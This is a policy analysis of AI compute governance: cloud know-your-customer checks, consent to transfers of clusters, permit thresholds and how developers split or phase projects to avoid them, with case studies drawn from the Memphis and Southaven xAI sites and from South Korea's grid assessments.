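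Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. E&E News' *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center* reports that more than 30 gas turbines powered the site when it opened in 2024 and ran for nearly a year without Clean Air Act permits. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

In the first half of 2026, the cluster's parent company, user and main purpose all changed. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026) reports that xAI merged with SpaceX early in the year and the combined AI business became SpaceXAI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would take more than 300 MW of computing capacity at the site. Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer cluster, Colossus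 2. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes the new purpose as inference and reports that Anthropic is using the chips to raise customers' usage limits.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 276,000 H100s and cost $12.9 billion. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten and a half days. Training would probably take longer, because the site mixes three types of chip. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and delays when connecting the site to its other data centres. The report put the rent at $1.25 billion a month, so a year's rent would exceed Epoch's estimate of what the site cost to build.

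Officials do not appear to have published a decision on the lease, and the usual approvals did not require one. The chips stayed in Memphis, so the export rules didn't apply. Neither the turbines' emissions nor the land approvals depend on whose model is running.

The only reported assessment of the new user was Musk's. He met Anthropic's senior staff over about a week and wrote that "no one set off my evil detector," according to the trade publication Capacity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, but gave no standard for judging harm. If the contract contains such a clause, SpaceX, a competing developer, has a power over this cluster that no regulator has, though it would lose a very large rent by using it.

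### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Cloud companies already track how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so that they can bill for them. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed adding checks like those banks carry out. Before a customer's use reached a set number of operations, initially about what it took to train GPT-4, the provider would have to verify the customer company and its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning people who control the customer company or own at least 25% of it.

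The customer would have to say in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. The provider would then watch for changes, such as a deployment customer's usage beginning to look like training. It would report high-risk customers to the government and keep a record of anyone it refused.

Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting law from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

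A developer could likewise divide its work among several cloud companies. In a comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggested that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. A cryptographic technique could show a provider when one of these customers was also renting heavily elsewhere, without disclosing the rest of either provider's customer list. Heim and Egan also proposed that the department collect totals for each region every six months. They favor controls on rented computing because a provider can cut a customer off at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after the sale.

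*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. Applying the hardware estimate of training compute to everything a customer rents gives an upper limit on the size of its largest training run. The pattern of use helps distinguish training from deployment, because a frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy while exchanging little data with the internet.

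In one experiment, software distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The conditions were simpler than in a commercial data centre, where jobs and hardware vary more and a customer may disguise its work. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate could be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

One estimate is that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. If each chip is assumed to perform a round 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips could therefore miss a run above the threshold. Total operations are a safer measure, but the provider should also watch computing speed, since a customer may do only part of a run on the provider's machines.

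Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also enforce permits by refusing computing to unlicensed developers or stopping a run that exceeds its approved total, with a way for the customer to appeal. They warn that a provider and a developer with close financial ties would both have reason to under-report. SpaceX and Anthropic have a different conflict of interest, because records of Anthropic's work would be valuable to a competitor. In either case, an independent examiner would need to check the provider's reports. All three works share Heim as an author, so they are closer to one developing proposal than to three independent endorsements.

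### Customer rules in late 2026

The United States appears to have no rule in force that requires cloud companies to report large AI training by domestic customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to identify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as a proposal. Even a final version would not have covered Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, because Anthropic is a domestic customer.

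The export rule of November 2026 comes closest to regulating a change of user. Chips already installed abroad can need a new licence if the data centre starts renting out more than 12 million TPP of capacity to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule combines the capacity of data centres that share work and counts access through intermediaries.

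Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers computing used to train models for the restricted companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

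The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that providing computing power was outside its export regulations, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House has passed that bill but the Senate has not, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

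A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Under its own policy, Nvidia will not sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A very large cloud company could stay within that limit and still rent a Chinese developer enough chips for a frontier training run.

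Without regular customer reports, investigators have to reconstruct who used the chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under investigation for possible diversion of chips. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

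### How reactors and hospital beds change hands

In nuclear licensing, the regulator approves the permit holder as well as the plant. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody may transfer a reactor licence, directly or through a change in control of the holder, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The commission examines whether the new holder has the money and technical skill to run the plant safely. It publishes the application, and people whose interests the transfer could affect can request a hearing.

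The rule also applies to reorganisations at the parent-company level. When the utility group Exelon separated its power stations into a new company, Constellation, it applied for consent in February 2021 and received it in November. The reactors stayed in place and kept most of their staff. A similar rule for computing would have required consent to the merger of xAI and SpaceX.

A regulator can review a plant's owner and its purpose separately, as happened with the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan. In December 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consented to Entergy's sale of the plant to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. When Holtec later decided to restart the reactor instead, it needed further approvals, which the commission granted in July 2025. Similarly, a company could get consent to buy a cluster's chips for deployment but have to apply separately to train a frontier model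 on them.

The comparison is weaker for leases, because a developer that rents a cluster controls what the chips compute and so is more like a reactor's operator than a company that buys its electricity. The commission has little reason to examine the electricity buyer, which cannot control how the reactor runs.

Hospitals in states with certificate-of-need laws can often transfer permitted beds with less scrutiny than adding new ones would bring. Michigan generally lets a hospital move licensed beds to another hospital in the same planning group, even one with a different owner. The receiving hospital needs state approval but does not have to prove that the area needs more beds, because the area's total stays the same.

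A transfer can make an important change in who benefits from capacity without changing the total. In 2002 Michigan's legislature allowed two hospital systems to move beds from Detroit to new hospitals in its suburbs. The state gained no beds, but Detroit lost some to wealthier places. Moving chips can also change what they can be used for, which is much less true of hospital beds. Fifty thousand chips added to an existing cluster may let a developer train a model that neither group of chips could have trained alone in the same time.

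### No transfer, consent or free trade

No government appears to have issued tradable permits for AI computing, but the effect of free trade under a total cap is easy to calculate. Suppose a regulator caps computing power at 100 units, each of which sustains 10¹⁸ operations per second. Firm A holds 60 units and Firm B holds 40. A training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

| Situation | Units A can use | Units B can use | Total | A's largest 90-day run |
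|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 60 | 40 | 100 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| B sells 30 units to A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| B leases 30 units to A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A buys the whole of B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The sale leaves the total unchanged but increases A's largest possible run by half. A cap on total capacity therefore doesn't limit the largest run. The lease has the same effect, but a register of permit holders would still list 60 units for A and 40 for B. These figures assume A can link all its chips efficiently. SpaceX's difficulties in Memphis suggest the real gain could be smaller, particularly if the units differ in type or are far apart.

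Free trade works better for pollution permits, such as the sulphur dioxide allowances that the United States has long let power stations trade, where the main aim was to reduce total emissions, whichever plant they came from. A cap on computing might likewise suit a government concerned about total electricity use, but one concerned about the capability of the most powerful model also needs a limit on each user. If that limit were 70 units, including leased chips, A could acquire only 10 from B. A could still match the 90-unit run by using its original 60 units for 135 days, so the regulator would need a separate limit on the size of a run.

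A ban on transfers is simpler. The permit ends when the holder sells the site, and the buyer applies as if for a new cluster. Officials then examine each new owner, but valuable chips may sit idle during the review. Lenders would also hesitate to finance a site whose permit they couldn't pass to a buyer after a default. Companies could avoid the ban by selling shares or renting out the machines, unless it also covered changes of control and leases.

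Requiring the regulator's consent to a transfer seems the best fit for large clusters, because the regulator can ask who the new user is and how much computing it will control in total. The main drawback is delay. Exelon's review took about nine months, and at the reported rent for Colossus 1, leaving the chips idle that long would cost the owner about $11 billion. A regulator could shorten the wait by approving developers in advance, then checking only a developer's new computing total and intended use when it rents a cluster.

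Requiring consent for every rental would be unworkable, since a cloud company may have thousands of customers who each use a few chips for an afternoon. Consent could be required once a customer has enough capacity for a frontier run, counting its affiliates' capacity and what it rents from other providers. Customer checks would give the regulator the information to apply that rule. A developer that already held a permit would need new consent if another lease took it past its approved total.

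## Handling small expansions and split projects

A developer can get more computing power without buying or renting anyone else's cluster by adding a little to its own site every few months, building several small sites instead of one large one, or replacing its chips with better ones. Permit systems usually exempt some of these changes from full review. If a site has 50,000 chips and 5% of them fail in a year, the operator has to replace about seven a day, and no agency could hold a hearing on each. Requiring approval for every change would also discourage useful ones, such as better cooling or fire protection. These exemptions fail when small changes add up to a project that officials would have wanted to examine.

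### Growth of 10% a quarter

If a rule lets the owner of a 100 MW site add 10% of its current size each quarter without review, the additions compound, and after two years the site draws 100 × 1.1⁸ = 214 MW. The largest single addition is under 20 MW. At 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, the site has grown from 50,000 chips to 107,000 with no review since the original permit.

The wording of the exemption makes a large difference:

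| What the 10% applies to | Size after two years |
|---|---|
| The site's current size | 214 MW |
| The size in the original permit | 180 MW |
| The gap between the current size and a 200 MW ceiling | 157 MW |
| All additions since the last full review, taken together | 110 MW |

The 110 MW result comes from a cumulative limit, which stops this kind of growth most reliably. Its main drawback is that an owner at 109 MW who wants 2 MW more has to go through the same full review as a large project. Owners would probably respond by requesting more capacity than they need in their first application, so reviewers would have to judge capacity that might not exist for years. A regulator could let approval for unused capacity expire and limit the later review to what has changed since the earlier one.

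### Minor changes in air, nuclear and hospital law

American air rules show how a limit that looks cumulative can miss a series of small expansions. A change at a major source of pollution needs a full New Source Review permit if it causes a significant increase in emissions, which for nitrogen oxides usually means 40 tons a year. Officials first look at the project's own increase. They add the site's other increases and decreases from roughly the past five years only if that increase is significant. A company could therefore carry out five separate projects of 39 tons each, adding 195 tons a year, without officials ever counting them together.

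Congress set a stricter test for areas with serious or severe ozone pollution, where an increase counts as minor only if it and the site's other net increases over five consecutive calendar years total no more than 25 tons. Elsewhere, under its aggregation rule, the EPA treats nominally separate changes as one project if they are "substantially related", technically or economically. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related. A company can therefore try to avoid aggregation by spacing its changes at least three years apart, though the agency can rebut the presumption with evidence such as a shared budget.

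Operating permits have a separate procedure for minor changes. A state may let the company make the change as soon as it applies. To qualify, the change must not break any existing requirement, need a New Source Review permit, significantly alter the monitoring, or relax a limit that the company accepted to avoid stricter rules. The last condition would be useful for computing, because a developer that promised to stay at 74 MW to avoid a 75 MW threshold couldn't use the quick procedure to raise the figure later.

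Nuclear law relies less on size. The owner of a reactor may change the plant without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval if the change doesn't alter the licence's technical specifications and passes eight tests. The change must not cause more than a minimal increase in:

- the frequency of an accident that the safety analysis already covers;
- the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction;
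- the consequences of such an accident;
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

The change also must not make possible a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result, exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the approved method of analysis. If it fails any test, the owner needs a licence amendment before making the change. Under industry guidance that the commission has endorsed, an increase in radiation dose is "minimal" if, among other conditions, it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Each increase narrows the gap and so reduces the allowance for the next one, as in the 157 MW row of the table.

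The owner applies these tests itself, keeps the records and sends the commission a summary at least every two years. Self-assessment saves time but depends on the owner's judgement. At San Onofre in California, the owner replaced the steam generators between 2009 and 2011, largely under this rule. A tube in one leaked in January 2012, inspectors found that other tubes were wearing unexpectedly fast, and the plant never restarted. The commission's inspector general later concluded that its staff had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in the owner's evaluation.

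Hospital rules tend to be cruder and easier to apply. Illinois requires a permit if a hospital adds more than 20 beds or more than 10% of its capacity, whichever is less, over two years. A 300-bed hospital can add 20 beds without a permit, and a 120-bed hospital can add 12. The limit applies to each two-year period, not to all growth since the last review, so the larger hospital could add 100 beds over a decade without a permit. Illinois also has a spending threshold, which rises with inflation, so an expensive project can require a permit even if it adds no beds.

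A sensible exemption for AI computing would combine elements of all three. A cumulative limit would cover growth in size. A test like the nuclear one would cover small changes that create a new kind of danger, such as connecting a deployment cluster to a training cluster next door. The developer could apply the second test itself for routine work, but officials would need to check a sample of its decisions.

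### Sixteen sites of 74 MW

A developer can also split a project into small sites from the start. If a law requires a permit at 75 MW but counts each site separately, a developer could build sixteen 74 MW sites, with a total of 1,184 MW, without needing a permit for any of them. The developer wouldn't have to connect the sites to train a frontier model, because each one, with Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation, could perform 10²⁶ operations on its own in about a month.

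The best evidence that developers respond to a data-centre trigger in this way comes from South Korea. Since August 2024 the country has required a grid-impact assessment for projects of 10 MW or more, first as a pilot and, from 16 November 2026, under permanent rules. Officials score each project on technical and non-technical criteria, and a data centre needs 75 points in the Seoul area but 70 elsewhere, according to the law firm Yulchon's briefing *Enactment Of The Operating Rules For Power System Impact Assessments* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Government* reports that the trigger also covers an operator whose expansion would bring its total to 10 MW or more. So a company can't avoid the assessment by starting at 6 MW and adding 5 MW later.

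Developers had a strong reason to avoid it in the capital area. Between August 2024 and March 2026, 522 data-centre requests there went through an initial technical review, and 279 failed because the grid couldn't supply them. Only 10 of 24 projects then passed the main review, and only one of those was in Seoul. In the rest of the country, about 90% passed. These figures come from ministry data in 머니투데이's *'수도권 데이터센터' 몰리지만…전력망 '감당불가'→지방이 대안?* (2026).

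Applications for less than 10 MW then rose sharply. 세계일보's *내 집 옆 전자파 공포” vs “미니 DC, 지나친 우려* (2026) counted them using the national power company's records, which a member of parliament had obtained. There was one in 2023, two in 2024, 33 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, 63 of them in the capital area. The records omit cancelled applications and sites that already have their power, so they probably undercount the early years. Even so, about three-quarters of the data-centre applications from 2025 and 2026 were below the trigger.

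Developers explain the growth differently, saying they want small data centres near their customers, most of whom are in and around Seoul. That would explain the location more easily than the timing. 최 (2026), in *대형 막히자 '9㎿'로 몰린다…수도권 '소형 AIDC' 급증*, links the growth to expected demand for AI and to the near-closure of the capital area to large sites. The Asia Business Daily's *If 100km Away from Capital Area, Circuit Fees Increase* had reported an industry warning that the 10 MW threshold could encourage small, inefficient data centres there.

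The published counts group all sites below 10 MW together, so they can't show how many applicants chose 9.9 MW. Some sites are far below the 10 MW threshold for the assessment, including one under construction in Seoul's Geumcheon district with a capacity of 4.98 MW. The threshold probably encouraged small projects, but the data don't show how many would otherwise have been large.

Splitting is easier to suspect in Gwacheon, just south of Seoul, where developers plan five data centres in one district with a combined 50 MW. Opponents told 세계일보 that the backers had used separate companies to avoid the assessment, and asked the authorities to clarify whether adjacent sites with the same real owner count together. The sites average exactly 10 MW, so either the total is rounded or at least one site is large enough to need an assessment. Former landowners who are co-developing the project gave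 a different motive, saying that offices would not make enough money on the land and that only data centres could save their investment company from bankruptcy.

According to Yulchon, the permanent rules apply to a "business entity" that intends to use at least 10 MW. That wording leaves open whether separate companies with a common backer count as one entity.

South Korea may soon have a second, higher threshold. A draft decree of 20 November 2026 would exempt AI data centres of up to 50 MW outside the capital area, including expansions and conversions of existing buildings, according to *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화* (강, 2026). Officials had considered 100 MW but were concerned about local grids. During the pilot, data-centre projects outside the capital area averaged about 109 MW, based on totals in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* (이, 2026), so some developers may find it worthwhile to split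 a project into two or three. The exemption reflects grid concerns, and a safety permit could not sensibly copy it, because a 50 MW site with Blackwell chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in under five days.

England has had the same problem with solar farms. Those above 50 MW needed consent from the national government, and developers designed many of them at 49.9 MW. The government raised the threshold to 100 MW at the end of 2025, partly to end this distortion. Evidence from Texas is weaker, because a request for between 25 and 75 MW doesn't show that a developer was avoiding the 75 MW rules.

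### Deciding which sites belong together

An aggregation rule has to state what makes several sites one project. US air pollution law generally combines equipment that is on the same or adjacent land, under common control and in the same industrial group. This test works for two halls on one campus, but it would not cover sixteen sites in sixteen counties. Neither would Minnesota's rule on a "combination of plants at a single site", which applied to Amazon's 250 generators.

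Common control is also hard to prove when a separate company owns each site. Illinois uses simpler evidence for hospitals, counting several pieces of work as one project if a single construction contract or debt issue covers them. An official can check a loan document in an afternoon, whereas tracing the real owners of five companies could take months. But a developer with good lawyers would soon avoid the debt test by taking out a separate loan for each site.

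For frontier AI, the rule should probably apply to a site's user as well as its owner. Five independent landlords could each lease a 74 MW site to the same developer without knowing about the others. Requiring the landlords to add up the total would be unfair and often impossible, so the duty would have to fall on the developer. The abandoned American export quotas treated small orders similarly, applying one allowance to a whole corporate group.

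Aggregation causes problems even when officials apply it well. Neighbours with a shared substation but no business connection might have to prove that they are separate. Lenders may not know whether a project needs a permit until a regulator rules on it. If four sites are already running and a fifth takes the group over the permit threshold, the regulator would also have to choose between reviewing only the fifth, which would reward starting small, and reviewing all five.

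Air law is stricter in a related case. When a source becomes major only because its owner relaxes an earlier limit on its capacity, the agency reviews it as though construction had not yet begun. This removes most of the advantage of phasing, but it can be expensive for the owner because a change that would have been cheap at the design stage may require rebuilding a finished hall. A permit law could reduce this cost by specifying for developers at the start which later phases will count.

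### More computing from the same megawatts

Neither a cumulative limit in megawatts nor an aggregation rule would catch a site that gets faster without drawing more power. Suppose a 100 MW site holds 71,400 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 7.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The owner replaces them with chips that perform 2.5 times as many operations per watt. The site still draws 100 MW, but its peak speed is now 1.8 × 10²⁰, above the revoked executive order's 10²⁰ threshold. It can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days instead of 40.

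On the assumptions used for the earlier conversions, replacing H100s with Blackwell chips multiplies a site's computing power by 1.75, so a factor of 2.5 would take somewhat more than one such replacement. Better cooling can add to the gain. Cutting a site's PUE, the efficiency measure that Singapore uses, from 1.5 to 1.2 makes 25% more electricity available for chips. Together with a 2.5-fold gain from new chips, this would multiply the site's computing power by about 3.1. If the owner also used the full 10% allowance every quarter, the site would have 6.7 times its original computing power after two years without a review.

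The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Duke had replaced parts of its coal-fired units so they could run longer each day. It argued that it needed no new permit because the units' hourly emissions had not increased. The Court held that the law did not require the EPA to use an hourly measure, so the agency could count emissions over the year. A megawatt limit on computing has the same weakness as Duke's hourly measure, because the regulated figure can stay the same while what the regulator wants to limit increases.

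A second trigger, set in operations per second, would close this gap. The owner would need a new review if the site's peak speed had risen by, say, 50% since the last review, even if its power had not changed. The regulator would need an inventory of the chips and would have to protect it, because the information is commercially valuable. It would also have to review every large site again whenever the owner replaced the chips. If that happened every five years, the trigger would work much like the renewal of an air operating permit, and a fixed renewal date might be easier to plan for.

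A strict upgrade rule could also discourage companies from replacing inefficient equipment. Economists have long argued that tough rules for new coal plants encouraged owners to keep old, dirty ones running. An AI company might likewise keep inefficient chips to avoid a review, and so use more electricity for the same work. The moratorium bill before Congress carries an extreme form of this risk because it would ban upgrades altogether. A regulator could reduce the risk by exempting efficiency gains if the owner lowered the site's power limit to match. In the example, the owner would need to cut the limit from 100 MW to 40 MW to keep its computing power unchanged.

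Requiring notice before every change would be the remedy that burdens the owner least. The South Korean draft would similarly require operators to notify the government before construction and again 30 days before a site opens, 강 reports. Notice becomes closer to a permit if officials can order a full review within a fixed period and the owner has to wait until that period ends. Most of the work would fall on the regulator, which could receive thousands of notices and read very few. Exempting replacements of failed chips with the same model would eliminate most of these notices.

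### Changes to an approved model

Much as an owner can modify a site, a developer can modify an approved model by training it further, connecting it to new tools or letting it reason for longer. ControlAI's licensing plan includes an application licence partly to check that modified models still comply with the safety rules. Approval would be automatic for applications with "no significant capability upgrades".

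ControlAI's board would set the thresholds, but the brief doesn't specify who would decide whether a particular change exceeds them. If the developer decides, the arrangement resembles the nuclear rule, but without its eight tests or regular report. If a regulator has to test each application first, approval is no longer automatic. As a workable compromise, the developer could run a fixed set of tests and submit the results, and officials could repeat some of the tests.

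The other problem is that small additions can add up. Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks on a cyberattack test, and the regulator treats a rise of five percentage points as significant. Five updates of four points each would take the model to 60%, and each would be approved automatically. If the regulator compared each version with the last one that had a full review, it would catch this at the second update, when the total rise reaches eight points. Scores on a test with few tasks may vary by several points between runs, so a much lower threshold would also flag changes that are only noise.

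Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is easier to check than capability, but further training with far less than a third can remove a model's safeguards. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computation, and together add 90% without any of them passing the limit.

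Any size limit can miss a change in what the model does. The test used in nuclear licensing, whether a change could create a new type of accident, would translate well here. A modification would lose automatic approval if it gave the model a dangerous ability that the original review hadn't covered, however little it raised the model's average score. Connecting a chatbot to laboratory equipment might lose automatic approval for this reason, even if nobody had changed the model's weights.

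Since 2022, American medical-device law has let manufacturers ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes and how the company will test them. Once the agency approves it, the company can make those changes without a new application. An AI developer could submit a similar plan for frequent, routine updates. This would be harder for a general-purpose model, because such models sometimes develop abilities that nobody planned.

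### Training spread over many small sites

Aggregation becomes much harder if a developer deliberately splits a training run across many sites. Many proposed rules assume that frontier training needs one large cluster that inspectors can find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could instead use sites that are each too small to require registration. Rahman concludes that this looks technically feasible even for models above some current legal thresholds, though with a considerable loss of efficiency.

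This result comes from Rahman's simulation, which extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales. Nobody has shown that such a run could stay secret at frontier scale. The losses grow as the developer adds sites, so the method threatens low compute thresholds more than high ones. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed strict international limits on training. The paper finds a weakness in one of those proposals, so the institute's position is less likely to have shaped the result.

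A site permit is of little use against this kind of evasion. Each building might look like an ordinary small data centre, and Rahman points out that a regulator who found one could have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger run. The paper recommends measures that don't depend on the size of a building:

- **Chip tracking** would follow chips from the factory and show when one buyer, or several connected buyers, had acquired a large number.
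- Forensic accounting would look for the payments behind many small purchases and leases.
- Protection and rewards for whistleblowers would make it riskier to involve the staff that a large secret project needs.
- Registration triggers based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed would bring more of the useful hardware into view.

Tracking would miss many chips already sold, and the memory trigger would require more universities and small companies to register equipment they use for ordinary research. Registration costs much less than applying for a permit, so requiring it at that level seems reasonable, though requiring a full licence would not be.

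*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests hardware that lets a chip connect only to a fixed set of others. This would make it harder to assemble a large cluster from small orders. It would be less effective against the training methods Rahman describes, which reduce how much the sites need to communicate.

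## Finding approvals that skipped independent review

A developer that hides a training run among many small sites is evading the law. Other developers avoid review openly, because a statute exempts their project or an official agrees that it needs no permit. A project can therefore have all the required paperwork even though no independent reviewer has examined its main risk.

### Six questions to ask about an approval

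| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced the evidence? | Officials or outsiders took some of the measurements | All of it came from the applicant or its consultant |
| Who checked it? | A named official or expert with no stake in the project | Nobody, or a clerk who confirmed that the form was complete |
| Who paid the checker? | The public, or the applicant through a fee it can't withhold | The applicant, which also chose the checker |
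| Could the checker stop the project? | Yes, by refusing or setting binding conditions | No, only comment on it |
| Was the file public? | Neighbours could read and answer it before the decision | It came out later, in a lawsuit or records request |
| Did the check come before construction? | Yes | The equipment was already running |

A developer nearly always supplies most of the evidence, since nobody else knows its equipment as well. This is tolerable if a competent official can demand more. If the file is public, experts hired by opponents may catch what a busy official missed, but publication doesn't make the reviewer independent. The other four questions are stricter, because a bad answer to any of them means the project has not had an independent review.

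The six questions need to be answered separately for each risk, because a county's noise review can pass all six even if nobody has reviewed the exhaust from the turbines.

### Legal routes around a full review

Most exemptions had a sensible reason at first. Lawmakers regulate emergency equipment lightly because a hospital that has lost power can't wait for a hearing, and Maryland extended similar treatment to data centres' backup generators. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Energy Department issued emergency orders that let grid operators call on data centres' backup generators. Under the Federal Power Act, a company that exceeds a pollution limit to obey such an order does not break environmental law.

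An agency can also write a general permit for a whole class of projects, which saves its staff from reviewing hundreds of similar applications. The Army Corps of Engineers has one for commercial developments, Nationwide Permit 39, and its 2026 version names data centres. A developer can use it to fill up to half an acre of wetland. The developer must notify the Corps, but can usually start work if it hears nothing within 45 days. The public could comment when the Corps wrote the permit, but gets no hearing on each site.

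The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they approve or fund a major project. A categorical exclusion lets them skip the detailed study for a type of project that normally does little harm. In Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, President Trump told agencies to look for exclusions for data centres. He also told them to presume that federal funding doesn't trigger NEPA if it covers less than half of a project's cost. An AI campus with a federal loan for 40% of its cost could therefore avoid a study that the loan might once have required. The order's stated purpose was to speed up construction of AI infrastructure.

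The same order opened federal land to data centres. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, partly because they already had power infrastructure nearby. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government, so a developer on federal land can avoid a county vote. But a federal lease normally requires review under NEPA, so a federal review replaces the local one. If the agency then applies a categorical exclusion, the project gets neither review in full.

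Executive fast tracks set deadlines or give chosen projects priority. The order covers data centres that add more than 100 MW of new load for AI, so the hypothetical 500 MW campus would qualify. A deadline leaves the reviewer in place, but an engineer with two months to read a file will probably check less than one with a year. Changing what builders may do before they get a permit could matter more. EPA's data centre page lists a planned revision of "Begin Actual Construction", the point that a builder may not pass without a New Source Review permit. The agency has favoured letting builders put up parts that emit nothing while they wait. That would save months, but officials would find it harder to refuse the turbines once their foundations and the building they would power were in place.

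The argument for letting as-of-right projects skip a vote is that the community has already decided which uses belong in the district. xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux appliance factory on industrial land without a prior rezoning vote.

Confidentiality agreements keep facts from the people who vote or comment on a project, though the vote still takes place. Developers say these agreements protect trade secrets and land prices. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed one for a data-centre campus called Project Blue, and the county board approved the land sale and rezoning in June 2025, before the public knew that Amazon was the intended user. Tucson's council voted unanimously against the project that August, after Amazon's involvement became known and residents filled public meetings.

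Self-certification skips the most independent review, since the company itself declares that it meets the rules. Regulators accept this because they have few staff and the company knows its equipment. Nuclear law lets reactor owners assess minor changes for the same reasons. At xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, a consultant for the company emailed the state to report how many turbines had arrived and which pollution controls were working.

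### The Memphis turbines

The power plants for xAI's clusters used several of these routes. The turbines at Colossus 1 ran without permits at first because the Shelby County Health Department treated them as portable equipment, which it exempted for up to 364 days in one place.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, counted as many as 35 unpermitted turbines. xAI then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county's July 2025 permit covered 247 MW and limited the 15 turbines to about 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. It also capped formaldehyde just under the 10 tons at which a site becomes a major source of hazardous pollution.

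The county held a public hearing before issuing that permit, and its officials could have refused it. But they were judging machines that had already run for months. The permit covered none of the 20 machines that xAI removed, and nobody ever reviewed the plant at its full size.

### Southaven, from an email to 69 turbines

xAI's second cluster, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, but its power plant is about a mile away across the Mississippi border. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) includes the correspondence between the company and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality.

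| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | xAI's vice president of operations emails the state about plans for gas turbines |
| 29 July 2025 | The state replies that the turbines need no air permit |
| 1 August 2025 | The first three turbines are on site |
| 11 December 2025 | xAI's consultant reports 18 turbines in operation and nine more due within a week |
| 17 February 2026 | Residents attend a public hearing |
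| March 2026 | The state issues a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | The NAACP counts 57 temporary turbines |
| October 2026 | The number in dispute is 69 |

Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines* covers the hearing, and Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit* gives the June count. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gives the October figure. The details of the permanent plant are less certain and come from *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid.

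In a letter quoted by DeSoto County News, the state reasoned that each generator could count as mobile because it would "remain affixed to a portable unit (i.e., a flatbed trailer)." The state allowed turbines to run on this basis for up to 12 months.

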